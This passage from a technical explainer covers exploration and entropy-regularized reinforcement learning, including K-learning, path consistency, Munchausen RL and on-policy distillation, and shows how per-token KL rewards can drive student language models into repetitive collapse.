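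The agent believes that action 2 has a 50% chance of being the best. The softmax probability of 0.0037 is unrelated to this belief, even though control as inference describes it as a posterior probability given "optimality". O'Donoghue and colleagues consider this description misleading because the calculation conditions on an invented success variable and ignores the agent's uncertainty about the rewards.

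### K-learning

O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, had already proposed a remedy called K-learning. It keeps the softmax but replaces the expected reward of an action with

λ log E[exp(reward/λ)],

where the expectation is over the agent's beliefs about the action's average reward. This formula made agents reckless in random environments, where it covered chance events that happen anew each time. Here it covers only the agent's ignorance, which shrinks with experience. Once the agent has tried action 2, the uncertainty and the bonus both disappear.

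The table shows the probability of choosing action 2 when there are 100 actions:

| Temperature λ | Softmax over expected rewards | Softmax with the K-learning formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.0092 |
| 1 | 0.0037 | 0.0138 |
| 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.217 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 0.991 |

Lowering the temperature now makes the agent more likely to try the unknown action. In the experiment by O'Donoghue and colleagues, K-learning's regret stayed below about 2.2 for any number of actions, while the ordinary softmax's regret grew in proportion to the number of actions, even at the best temperature.

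For problems with several steps, K-learning uses the soft Bellman equations with a bonus of σ²/(2λn) added to each reward, where n counts the visits to that state and action. For a Gaussian belief with variance σ²/n, the formula above gives the mean plus this bonus. The temperature λ falls roughly as 1/√t, where t now counts episodes, so the bonus grows as √t/n. An action that the agent neglects therefore becomes steadily more attractive. The equations take an ordinary average over chance transitions, so the agent does not assume that those transitions will go in its favor.

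The resulting K-values are never below the expected optimal Q-values. For episodes of L steps, with S states, A actions and T steps in total, the regret grows as L³ᐟ²√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is within a factor of L of the best possible. The bound is an average over the agent's prior, so it assumes that the prior describes the problems the agent will face. The log-probability of an action is still exactly its K-value minus the soft value, divided by λ, but the K-value now includes the value of what the agent could learn by taking the action.

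O'Donoghue and colleagues then tested exploration over many steps in a task called DeepSea. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N×N grid and drops one row per step while moving left or right. Each move right gives a small negative reward, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. On a 20×20 grid, random choices succeed about once in a million episodes. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning, which uses the soft Bellman equations without the bonus, did not. The results were much the same with tables of values and with small neural networks.

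### Staying consistent from step to step

Representing uncertainty correctly at each state is still not enough. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) shows this with a chain of L states. The reward at the last state is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and is the same on every visit. At every earlier state, the agent can move right for a tiny negative reward or leave for a reward of zero.

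At each state, there is a 50% chance that moving right is the best action. But an agent that moves right with probability 0.5 at every state will almost always leave before the end, and going partway and then leaving cannot be optimal, whichever reward is at the end. The agent should therefore use the probability that an action is optimal given that all its earlier actions were. After the first move right, this probability is 1 for moving right again.

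| Policy | Probability of moving right at the first state | At later states | Expected episodes to reach the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning | 0.5 | 0.5 | At least of order 2ᴸ |
| Probability that the action is optimal | 0.5 | 0.5 | At least of order 2ᴸ |
| The same, given that earlier actions were optimal | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| VAPOR | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tarbouriech and colleagues propose VAPOR, which approximates the probability p that the optimal policy visits a given state and takes a given action there. Computing p exactly is usually infeasible. The approximation maximizes expected reward plus a bonus of σ√(−2 log p) for each state and action, where σ is the agent's uncertainty about that reward. A log-probability again acts as a reward, but here it is scaled by the agent's uncertainty. The bonus amounts to giving each state and action its own temperature, σ/√(−2 log p), which is zero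 once the agent knows the reward. A version for neural networks performed well on DeepSea and Atari games.

*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) adapts K-learning to algorithms that adjust a policy directly. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) steers exploration toward information gain.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, object to adding a bonus to the estimated reward, because that estimate may be badly wrong. Their method uses a weighted average of the estimated reward and the uncertainty, with more weight on the uncertainty when the agent knows little. They derive it from the success variables of control as inference, but the agent takes the best action under the modified reward, without a softmax. Their regret bound for discounted problems is nearly the best possible when the number of steps is large.

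### Where entropy still helps

Critics of softmax policies, including O'Donoghue and colleagues and Tarbouriech and colleagues, accept that they often work well. O'Donoghue and colleagues write that algorithms based on control as inference can perform extremely well when efficient exploration is not the bottleneck, and that they are easy to implement and to combine with neural networks. If rewards are frequent, for example, the agent soon learns which actions are better through ordinary random variation in its choices, and tracking its uncertainty precisely adds little. Tracking it also takes a lot of computation. O'Donoghue and colleagues had to train an ensemble of 20 networks to approximate the agent's beliefs in the neural-network versions of K-learning and Thompson sampling.

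Dai and Du list several uses for entropy besides exploration. Replacing the maximum with the soft value makes the Bellman equation smooth, which helps prove that learning algorithms converge. Soft updates also reduce a bias in ordinary Q-learning, where taking the maximum over noisy estimates tends to pick those that are too high. Some policies trained with an entropy bonus are provably robust to certain changes in the rewards or the environment.

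The smoothness of softmax also helps with statistical inference. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's age, and often predicts rewards with a simple linear model. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that, with two common ways of estimating the rewards, a softmax policy converges to a fixed policy if the temperature is high enough, even when the linear model is wrong. The researcher keeps the temperature high so that the data will support reliable conclusions, and gives up some reward to do so.

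## Reading values off a policy's log-probabilities

Softmax exploration starts with value estimates and computes a policy from them. We can also use the same equation in reverse. At the soft optimum,

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where V is the soft value, so the policy and the temperature are enough to calculate how much better one action is than another. At λ = 0.1, the engine owner keeps a worn engine about one time in ten. The log-probability of keeping it is 2.25 lower than that of replacing it, and multiplying by λ gives a difference of −0.225. The ordinary advantage of keeping a worn engine is −0.231, so the two nearly agree. At λ = 1 the same calculation gives +0.05, because the owner's later decisions are then much more random.

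The policy does not reveal V(s) itself, for which we also need the rewards.

### The duality of entropy and log-sum-exp

The conversion works in both directions because entropy and log-sum-exp are a conjugate pair. The conjugate of a function f is another function, f*(y), equal to the maximum over x of x·y − f(x). For well-behaved convex functions, taking the conjugate twice returns the original. Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, give the conjugate of the KL divergence from a fixed distribution as the logarithm of an average exponential. For entropy, the pair is

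V(Q) = max over π of [Σ π(a)Q(a) + λH(π)],

−λH(π) = max over Q of [Σ π(a)Q(a) − V(Q)].

The first line is the Gibbs variational principle. The second holds the policy fixed and maximizes over Q-values. The best Q-values are λ log π(a) plus the same arbitrary constant for every action. For example, with λ = 1 and a policy of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the Q-values 2, 1 and 0 score 1.575 − 2.408 = −0.833, which is minus the policy's entropy and the highest possible score. Equal Q-values score only −1.099.

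The logarithm comes from using the KL divergence as the penalty. Dai and Du show that, among the f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio between two distributions, only the KL divergence leads to an exponential formula. Suppose the penalty is instead half the average squared difference between π(a)/π₀(a) and 1, and the reference policy π₀ is uniform. For Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, the best policy then has probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0. These probabilities, rather than their logarithms, are evenly spaced like the Q-values, and the worst action has a log-probability of minus infinity.

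### Path consistency

In a deterministic environment, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(s′). Substituting this into the equation for the log-probability gives

V(s) − γV(s′) = r(s,a) − λ log π(a|s).

For a path of n steps, we multiply the equation for step t by γᵗ and add the results. As in the undiscounted case, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving

V(s₀) − γⁿV(sₙ) = Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ,aₜ) − λ log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

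*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) calls this path consistency. It holds for any sequence of actions, including bad ones, because a bad action's lower log-probability exactly offsets its lower reward. In Rahme and Adams's example with four trajectories, subtracting the log-probability from the reward gives 2.214, the soft value of the starting state, for the bad trajectory as well as the good ones.

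Ordinary Q-learning has no such correction. The value of a state is the expected return if the agent acts optimally from that state on, so the rewards that follow a bad action do not add up to the value of the starting state.

Conversely, when γ is below 1, any policy π and function V that satisfy the one-step equation for every state and action are optimal. Rearranging the equation gives π(a|s) = exp((r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s))/λ). These probabilities sum to one over actions, so V(s) must equal λ log Σ exp((r(s,a) + γV(s′))/λ), which is the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so V is the optimal value function and π is the optimal policy.

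An algorithm can therefore search for a policy and a value function that satisfy the equation. Path Consistency Learning (PCL), the method of Nachum and colleagues, uses one neural network for each. It adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation on short stretches of experience. The experience can come from the current policy, a store of old experience or an expert, and needs no reweighting. But it must cover enough states and actions, because a policy that satisfies the equation on only a few paths may not be optimal. In a variant called Unified PCL, a single network of Q-values supplies both the policy and the soft values. When each stretch is one step long, this variant is a form of soft Q-learning.

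Nachum and colleagues tested PCL on random decision trees and on simple algorithmic tasks such as reversing a string or adding numbers. PCL performed about as well as A3C, a widely used policy-gradient method, on several easy tasks and clearly better on the hard ones. It also beat a Q-learning baseline on every task. Adding ten expert trajectories to the stored experience improved results considerably on the hardest tasks. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a successor, Trust-PCL, which uses the same idea with a KL penalty.

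In a random environment, the equation holds only on average over next states, so squaring the error of single transitions biases the learned values. At λ = 1, the soft values of a good and a worn engine are 9.43 and 8.70. When the owner keeps a good engine, the discounted value of the next state is 0.33 above or below its mean, so each such transition has an error of ±0.33 even with the correct policy and values. These errors average to zero, but their squares average 0.107. Training can reduce the squared error by making the values of good and worn engines too similar.

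### Policy gradients and soft Q-learning

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, show that with a KL penalty, a policy-gradient method and soft Q-learning can make the same update. In the simplest case there is a single state. Any set of estimates Q(a) can be written as

Q(a) = V + λ log [π(a)/π₀(a)],

where π₀ is the reference policy, π is the softmax policy for these estimates, and V is their soft value. Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error ½(Q(a) − r)², whose gradient is

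(Q(a) − r)(∇V + λ∇log π(a)).

When we average over actions drawn from π, the terms with ∇log π add up to −λ times the gradient of E[r] − λKL(π‖π₀), the gradient that a policy-gradient method would follow. The terms with ∇V move V toward the average reward minus the KL penalty. Policy-gradient methods usually adjust V this way too, because they use a value estimate to reduce noise.

Suppose there are two actions with rewards 1 and 0, both estimates are 0, λ = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. With a learning rate of 1, the average Q-learning update raises the first estimate by 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. This update is the sum of a policy-gradient part and a value part. The policy-gradient part raises the first estimate by 0.25 and lowers the second by 0.25, which makes the first action more probable. The value part raises both estimates by 0.25, because V is 0 and the average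 reward is 0.5.

The same calculation works for sequences if the algorithm treats the learning targets as fixed during each update, as is common practice. The equivalence also has three other conditions:

- The actions must come from the current softmax policy. One-step Q-learning can learn from older data, but its updates are then no longer policy gradients.
- The updates are equal only on average, so their random variation can differ.
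- The value part must have a weight of 1/λ relative to the policy part.

The last condition mattered in experiments on Atari video games. At the usual temperature of 0.01, the value part has a weight of 100, compared with 0.5 in a well-tuned version of A3C, and both methods were unstable with the higher weight. After Schulman and colleagues rescaled the updates to the usual weight, Q-learning closely matched A3C's learning behavior. Richemond and Maginnis give a shorter proof of a weaker result, that the two methods agree once training has reached the optimum.

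Another of the Atari experiments shows that an arbitrary constant can affect learning. An entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, except that it adds λ log n to the reward at each step, where n is the number of actions. This constant would not affect the best policy if games had a fixed length, but Atari games vary in length, so it rewards the agent for staying alive. Soft Q-learning with the entropy bonus did slightly better than ordinary Q-learning, while the version with the KL penalty did worse. The gain may therefore have come from the constant.

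### Log-probabilities as sums of Q-values

Schulman and colleagues also connect Q-learning to the natural policy gradient, which changes each action's log-probability by an amount roughly proportional to its advantage. Mirror descent makes this change exactly. Let Qₖ be the Q-function of the current policy πₖ. The next policy maximizes

E[Qₖ(s,a)] − KL(π‖πₖ)/η

in each state, where η is a positive step size. This is the earlier choice with a reference distribution, where the reference is now the current policy and the temperature is 1/η. The solution is

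πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) exp(ηQₖ(s,a)).

Taking logarithms and repeating the update from the first policy π₁ gives

log πₖ₊₁(a|s) = log π₁(a|s) + η[Q₁(s,a) + … + Qₖ(s,a)] − c(s),

where c(s) normalizes the probabilities. The log-probability therefore accumulates the Q-functions of all earlier policies. To recover only the latest one, we need the log-ratio of the last two policies, which is ηQₖ minus a constant for each state.

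With η = 1, a uniform first policy and Q-values that stay at 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities after one update are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. After four updates they are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, the same as for a softmax policy with λ = 0.25. Each update adds 1 to the gap in log-probability between neighboring actions, while the gap in Q-value stays at 1.

Accumulation also helps when the Q-functions are noisy. The sum divided by k is an average, so errors that vary from one update to the next partly cancel. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) uses this to prove an error bound proportional to the horizon 1/(1−γ) instead of its square. For γ = 0.99, the two factors are 100 and 10,000.

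Several practical algorithms make approximately this update. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) limits the KL divergence between successive policies. *Lagrangian Duality in Reinforcement Learning* (Pasula, 2020) reviews a proof that one form of TRPO approximates mirror descent, with advantages in place of Q-values. Using advantages doesn't change the update, because they differ from Q-values by the same amount for every action in a state. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a similar update to the frequencies with which a policy visits each state and takes each action. These frequencies are not a normalized distribution, so the update's penalty only resembles a KL divergence.

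### Penalties that change the solution

A penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy changes the solution. With a uniform reference, a penalty weight of λ = 1 and Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the best action a probability of 0.665, however long training lasts. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Advantage Matching* (2026), a method for training language models, both define values with such a penalty at every step. At the optimum, λ log [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] equals the action's Q-value minus the soft value, in units that stay the same throughout training.

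In mirror descent, the reference is the previous policy, so it changes with each update. Once the policy stops changing, the penalty is zero, so the penalty affects the intermediate policies but not the final one. With exact Q-values, the policy approaches one that maximizes reward alone.

### Munchausen reinforcement learning

An agent can get the effect of a moving reference without storing its previous policy. *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2020) does this by adding a multiple of the log-probability of the agent's own action to its reward. The log-probabilities of a deterministic optimal policy would be a very strong learning signal, because they are zero for the best action and minus infinity for the others. The agent doesn't have that policy yet, so the method uses its current policy instead.

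The Munchausen method keeps the usual entropy bonus, −λ log π, for future actions but adds αλ log π(a|s) for the present one, with α between 0 and 1. The target for the new Q-value is

r(s,a) + αλ log π(a|s) + γE[V(s′)].

Since π is the softmax policy for the current estimates, λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Each update therefore carries over a fraction α of the difference between the old Q-value and soft value. In a one-step problem with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and α = 1, the Q-value gap between neighboring actions grows by 1 at every update, as in mirror descent. With α = 0.9, the gap approaches 10, the solution of g = 1 + 0.9g.

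Vieillard and colleagues prove that, in general, the method is equivalent to one with a KL penalty of weight αλ toward the previous policy and an entropy bonus of weight (1 − α)λ. Once the policy stops changing, the KL penalty is zero, and the policy is the soft optimum for temperature (1 − α)λ. The gaps between Q-values are 1/(1 − α) times as large as they would be under that entropy bonus alone. The paper prints this factor as (1 + α)/(1 − α), which does not follow from its own update and would give 19 instead of 10 for α = 0.9. We therefore get the true advantages by multiplying the final log-probabilities by (1 − α)λ rather than λ.

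With larger gaps, a small estimation error is less likely to change which action looks best. The method's policy is also easy to compute exactly, because it is a softmax over the current Q-values, so the theory about averaging errors still applies. With an explicit KL penalty, the new policy would depend on all earlier ones, and a neural network could represent it only approximately.

The experiments covered 60 Atari games, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human player gets 100%. Vieillard and colleagues modified DQN, the standard deep Q-learning agent, and IQN, which estimates the whole distribution of returns. C51 also estimates this distribution, and Rainbow combines C51 with other improvements.

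| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 71% |
| DQN with the Munchausen term | 340% | 124% |
| C51 | 339% | 111% |
| Rainbow | 414% | 150% |
| IQN | 441% | 139% |
| IQN with the Munchausen term | 563% | 165% |

The result in the last row was a record in 2020 for agents trained without large-scale parallel computation. The modified DQN beat DQN on 53 games, and the modified IQN beat IQN on 40. Part of the gain for DQN came from a better optimizer, which by itself made DQN competitive with C51. Adding only an entropy bonus did not improve the results further, but adding the Munchausen term did. The agents used α = 0.9 and λ = 0.03. The scaled log-probability was limited to a minimum of −1 because very improbable actions would otherwise have made training unstable.

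Larger gaps alone do not explain the improvement. On the game Asterix, an older method called advantage learning produced larger gaps than the Munchausen agent but scored about 13,000 points, compared with the Munchausen agent's 20,000. DQN with the better optimizer scored 15,000.

Later work examined the method under other forms of entropy. *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022) again derives the implicit KL penalty for any α. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) uses the connection with advantage learning to extend the benefit of KL regularization to Tsallis entropies. Policies regularized with these entropies can give an action zero probability, as in the policy with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and that action's log-probability is then negative infinity.

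### When a log-probability is not an advantage

A softmax policy satisfies λ log π = Q − V for the estimates that produced it, even if they are wrong. If all the engine owner's estimates are still zero, keeping and replacing a worn engine have equal log-probabilities, although the true difference in value is −0.231. Before convergence, log-probabilities can also depend on the initial policy and the number of updates, as they do in mirror descent. We cannot tell from the policy alone whether training has finished, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability is the soft optimum for some reward function. The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning.

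Even a fully trained policy's log-probabilities can give the wrong differences between Q-values if the policy comes from a restricted class. Suppose the Q-values are 2, 1 and 0 and λ = 1, but the policy must give the last two actions equal probability. The best such policy has probabilities of 0.691, 0.154 and 0.154. The first action's log-probability is 1.5 above the other two, although its Q-value is 1 above the second action's and 2 above the third's. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that KL-regularized policy iteration converges to the best policy within the allowed class when there are finitely many actions. But that policy's log-probabilities equal advantages only if the class contains the softmax policy.

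Without an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, the log-probabilities have no fixed scale. If one action is best, the optimal policy always takes it, and every other action has a log-probability of minus infinity, whether it is slightly worse or disastrous. During training the log-probabilities are finite, but if two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, an ordinary policy-gradient method keeps widening the gap between their log-probabilities for as long as it runs, while the difference in value remains 1.

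## Imitation as reinforcement learning with a log-likelihood reward

The scale of a policy's log-probabilities is fixed when the aim is to reproduce that policy. Suppose a learner has to imitate an expert whose probabilities we can compute, such as a small language model learning from a larger one. The expert's log-probabilities can then serve as the learner's rewards, and we don't need to know what the expert was trying to achieve. (If we have only samples of the expert's behavior, we have to estimate the reward, for example with a discriminator.)

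### Cloning the expert, or earning its log-probability

Behavioral cloning takes recorded states and actions from the expert and makes the expert's actions as probable as possible under the learner's policy π. In a given state, with π_E as the expert's policy, the quantity it maximizes is

E_expert[log π(a|s)] = −H(π_E) − KL(π_E‖π).

The learner cannot change the expert's entropy, so cloning minimizes the KL divergence from the expert to the learner (the forward KL).

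The alternative is to let the learner act and reward each action with log π_E(a|s). This method averages the expert's log-probability over the learner's actions, whereas cloning averages the learner's log-probability over the expert's actions. The blog commenters confused these two expectations.

Suppose the expert is an engine owner who replaces a worn engine with probability 0.6, and this is the only decision. Cloning chooses the learner's probability of replacing the engine, p, to maximize 0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. With the log-probability reward, the reward is log 0.6 ≈ −0.511 for replacing the engine and log 0.4 ≈ −0.916 for keeping it, so a learner that maximizes reward always replaces it.

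The divergence in the other direction, from the learner to the expert, shows what is missing. It is called the reverse KL, and its definition gives

−KL(π‖π_E) = E_learner[log π_E(a|s)] + H(π).

Minimizing the reverse KL is therefore the same as maximizing the log-probability reward plus the learner's entropy. This is the Gibbs variational principle with log π_E as the utility and a temperature of λ = 1. At a general temperature λ, which is the weight on the entropy, the best policy is proportional to π_E raised to the power 1/λ, so it reproduces the expert only when λ = 1. If the expert splits 60/40 between two actions, the best policy splits 69/31 at λ = 0.5 and 55/45 at λ = 2.

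Moving the entropy into the reward, as before, gives the log-ratio

log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s).

The same reward works for sequences, because the environment's transition probabilities again cancel in the ratio. Without discounting, the expected sum of log-ratios along the learner's trajectories is minus the KL divergence between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions, even in a random environment. The expert must give nonzero probability to every action the learner takes, or the reward is minus infinity.

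### When the learner cannot match the expert

Both divergences are zero when the learner matches the expert, so the choice between them matters most when an exact match is impossible. Suppose an expert walks around an obstacle by stepping left twice, with probability 0.6, or right twice, with probability 0.4. One step left and one step right, in either order, lead into the obstacle. The learner's second step cannot depend on its first.

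Under the forward KL, the learner goes left with probability 0.6 at each step and hits the obstacle 48% of the time. Under the reverse KL, any chance of hitting the obstacle makes the divergence infinite, so the learner always goes left, with a divergence of 0.511. Researchers call the forward KL "mode-covering" because minimizing it pushes the learner to cover everything the expert does, and the reverse KL "mode-seeking" because minimizing it can lead the learner to copy only one of the expert's habits.

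Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation*, found a similar pattern when they combined four specialist language models into one. They measured how often a model succeeded in all four of four attempts at a customer-support task for a telephone company:

| Training method | 8-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist for this task | 67.8% | 76.4% |
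| Cloning this specialist alone | 67.7% | 74.7% |
| Cloning all four specialists | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| Reverse KL on the learner's own responses | 58.3% | 72.2% |
| Cloning all four, then reverse KL | 69.4% | 74.7% |

Cloning a single specialist worked well, so Wang and colleagues attribute the losses from cloning all four to mode-covering. The reverse KL alone did badly on the smaller model. It can only improve on responses that the learner already produces, so it needs a good starting point.

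The direction of the divergence and the source of the states are separate choices, since we can also compute the forward KL on states that the learner reaches. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) compared all four combinations in language models. The forward KL raised the learner's entropy and the reverse KL lowered it, regardless of the source of the text. Training on the learner's own text raised entropy slightly, but the effect of the divergence was two to three times larger.

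### On-policy distillation

Cloning can leave a learner unprepared for its own mistakes. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model that departs from the expert's path at 1% of tokens has a 0.7% chance of staying on it for 500 tokens. Once it leaves that path, it has to continue a kind of text it may never have seen in training. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares cloning to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

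On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own text, scored by a teacher model. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Thinking Machines Lab describes an algorithm with four steps:

1. The student writes responses to a set of prompts, and the program records the log-probability of each token.
2. The teacher model processes each response once and returns the log-probability it would have given to each of the same tokens.
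3. The reward for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. A policy-gradient update changes the student's probabilities, treating the rewards as fixed numbers.

Many programs for training language models already subtract a KL penalty for diverging from a reference policy. They can run this algorithm by using the teacher as the reference policy and setting the task reward to zero.

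In one example, the question was how many ice cubes remain whole in a frying pan. The student treated it as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The tokens that began the misleading phrases received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

Per-token rewards give the student much more information than a single mark for the final answer. The "Qwen3 Technical Report" compares two ways of training a language model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from a strong teacher raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab also used on-policy distillation to raise a cloned student's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. By extrapolating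 a trend, the lab estimated that further cloning would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation.

### Crediting a token for what follows

An early token affects every later state, so it also affects the later log-ratios. Let rₜ be the log-ratio reward of token t in a response of T tokens. To reduce the KL divergence between whole responses, the policy gradient must weight token t by

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T.

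Rewards from before token t drop out because the token cannot affect them. Most programs also drop later rewards and use rₜ alone, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the resulting update is unbiased for the divergence at each token when the preceding text is fixed, but generally biased for the divergence between whole responses.

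Suppose the teacher begins with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. The student can continue exactly like the teacher after A, but after B its continuations diverge from the teacher's by at least 1 nat. If each token gets credit only for its own log-ratio, the student also chooses A and B equally often. If each token also gets credit for later log-ratios, the student chooses A with probability 0.731, because it cannot continue B as the teacher would. If it could match the teacher after both tokens, the two methods would have the same optimum.

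The longer sum makes the update noisier. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, show that the worst-case bound on the update's variance grows as T⁴ with the full sum and as T² with single log-ratios, where T is the response length. Making responses ten times longer raises the first bound by a factor of 10,000 and the second by a factor of 100. In their small simulated tasks, giving more weight to later rewards made training less stable.

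Experiments with language models have given conflicting results about which method is better. Thinking Machines Lab found no benefit from discount factors above zero. When *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one, the full sum reduced the divergence faster, and variance reduction helped considerably. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *β-OPSD*, included later log-ratios with a discount factor below 1 and report that this contributed to their method's gains on mathematics problems. Later log-ratios therefore seem to contain useful information if the method can control the noise.

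### How much of the log-ratio matters

Even a single log-ratio is a noisy signal. Its average over the student's choices is minus the KL divergence, so it tends to be negative. Fu and colleagues found that most sampled tokens received negative rewards. The update can still make the right tokens more probable, because probabilities must sum to one, so tokens with smaller penalties can gain probability from those with larger ones. But a few tokens with positive rewards can dominate training. *KL for a KL* (2026) notes that computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary removes the noise from sampling the token, and that using only the most probable tokens takes less computation.

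Fu and colleagues compared the two models on the tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 28.2% before training, 36.4% after training with single sampled tokens and 41.7% after training with their method. Much of the difference between the two methods arose because the models sometimes split the same text into different tokens, so the teacher gave low probability to text it would have split differently. Ignoring the affected special tokens raised the accuracy of the single-token method to 40.7%.

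The size of the reward may matter less than its sign. In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) replaced the log-ratio with +1 when the teacher gave the token a higher probability than the student did, and −1 when it gave a lower one. For one pair of models, the average mathematics score was 65.1% with this reward and 64.1% with the log-ratio. For another pair, the scores were 22.2% and 21.2%. On programming tasks, the two rewards led to nearly equal scores.

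The engine example shows why this can work. If the learner replaces a worn engine 70% of the time and the expert does so 60% of the time, replacing earns −1 and keeping earns +1 until the learner's rate falls below 60%, when the signs reverse. The log-ratio also gives the size of the error, but a learner that returns to similar states many times can find the right probability from the sign alone.

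In the first pair of models, Lin and colleagues also tried giving +1 to tokens whose log-ratio was above 0.8 and nothing to the rest. Fewer than 1.5% of tokens received a reward, yet the score was 64.5%. Giving every token +1 reduced the score to 40.3%.

### Why repetition can score well

A teacher that would almost never start a repetitive loop may still give high log-probabilities to its continuation, because a language model can often predict the next token confidently when the same words have just appeared in the same order. A token that the teacher predicts with probability 0.99 lowers the total reward by only 0.01 nats. A hundred such tokens lower it by 1.0 nats, which is less than a single token with probability 0.3 does.

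The log-ratio does not solve this problem. If the student also predicts the repeated token with probability 0.99, the reward is zero, so it does not discourage the repetition. Fu and colleagues show a response in which the student repeats itself and the teacher's probabilities stay close to the student's.

The penalty falls mainly on the tokens that start the loop. Suppose the student starts a loop with probability 0.1 and the teacher would do so with probability 0.001. The log-ratio for that step is −4.6, but averaged over a response of 8,000 tokens it is only −0.0006 per token. If each token is also credited with the log-ratios that come after it, starting a loop can even score higher than continuing normally, because rewards inside the loop are near zero, while in a normal continuation the two models' probabilities often differ.

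### Gains and collapse in practice

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in three settings. In two of them, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the teachers, JustRL and DeepScaleR, were versions of that model trained further with reinforcement learning. In the third, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Each token's reward was its own log-ratio, and training also included a very small penalty for moving away from the initial student.

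The table shows the results for two of the teachers on the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Responses that hit the length limit | Severely repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
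| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

To test whether the successful students had learned to solve new problems, Cui and colleagues sampled 256 responses per problem from each model. The trained students did much better with only one or a few attempts, but the initial student caught up as the number of attempts grew. For every problem that only a trained student had solved, they drew another 768 responses from the initial student and checked the solutions by hand. In each case, either the initial student had a valid solution or the trained student's solution was invalid.

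The initial student could solve 73 problems in total. The student trained with JustRL solved 65 of these, and the one trained with DeepScaleR solved 63. Only the initial student received the extra attempts, so the lower counts do not show that training removed abilities. The trained students improved by solving the same problems more reliably. With JustRL as the teacher, the success rate rose on 90.6% of the problems that the initial student could already solve.

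The student of Qwen3-4B collapsed even though its training loss fell smoothly. To find the cause, Cui and colleagues ranked the initial student's responses by average log-ratio per token. The highest-ranked responses were shorter and more often correct when JustRL was the teacher, but with Qwen3-4B they were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct. These long, repetitive responses were rare before training, but they received high rewards, and training made them common. Larger Qwen3 teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, produced a similar failure.

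Thinking Machines Lab called the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behavior that is probable under the teacher. This holds for the divergence between whole responses, but a low per-token average is much weaker evidence. The collapsed student hit the length limit 99.4% of the time, and its teacher 2.1% of the time. That difference requires a divergence of at least 3.8 nats between whole responses, which could average less than 0.0005 nats per token.

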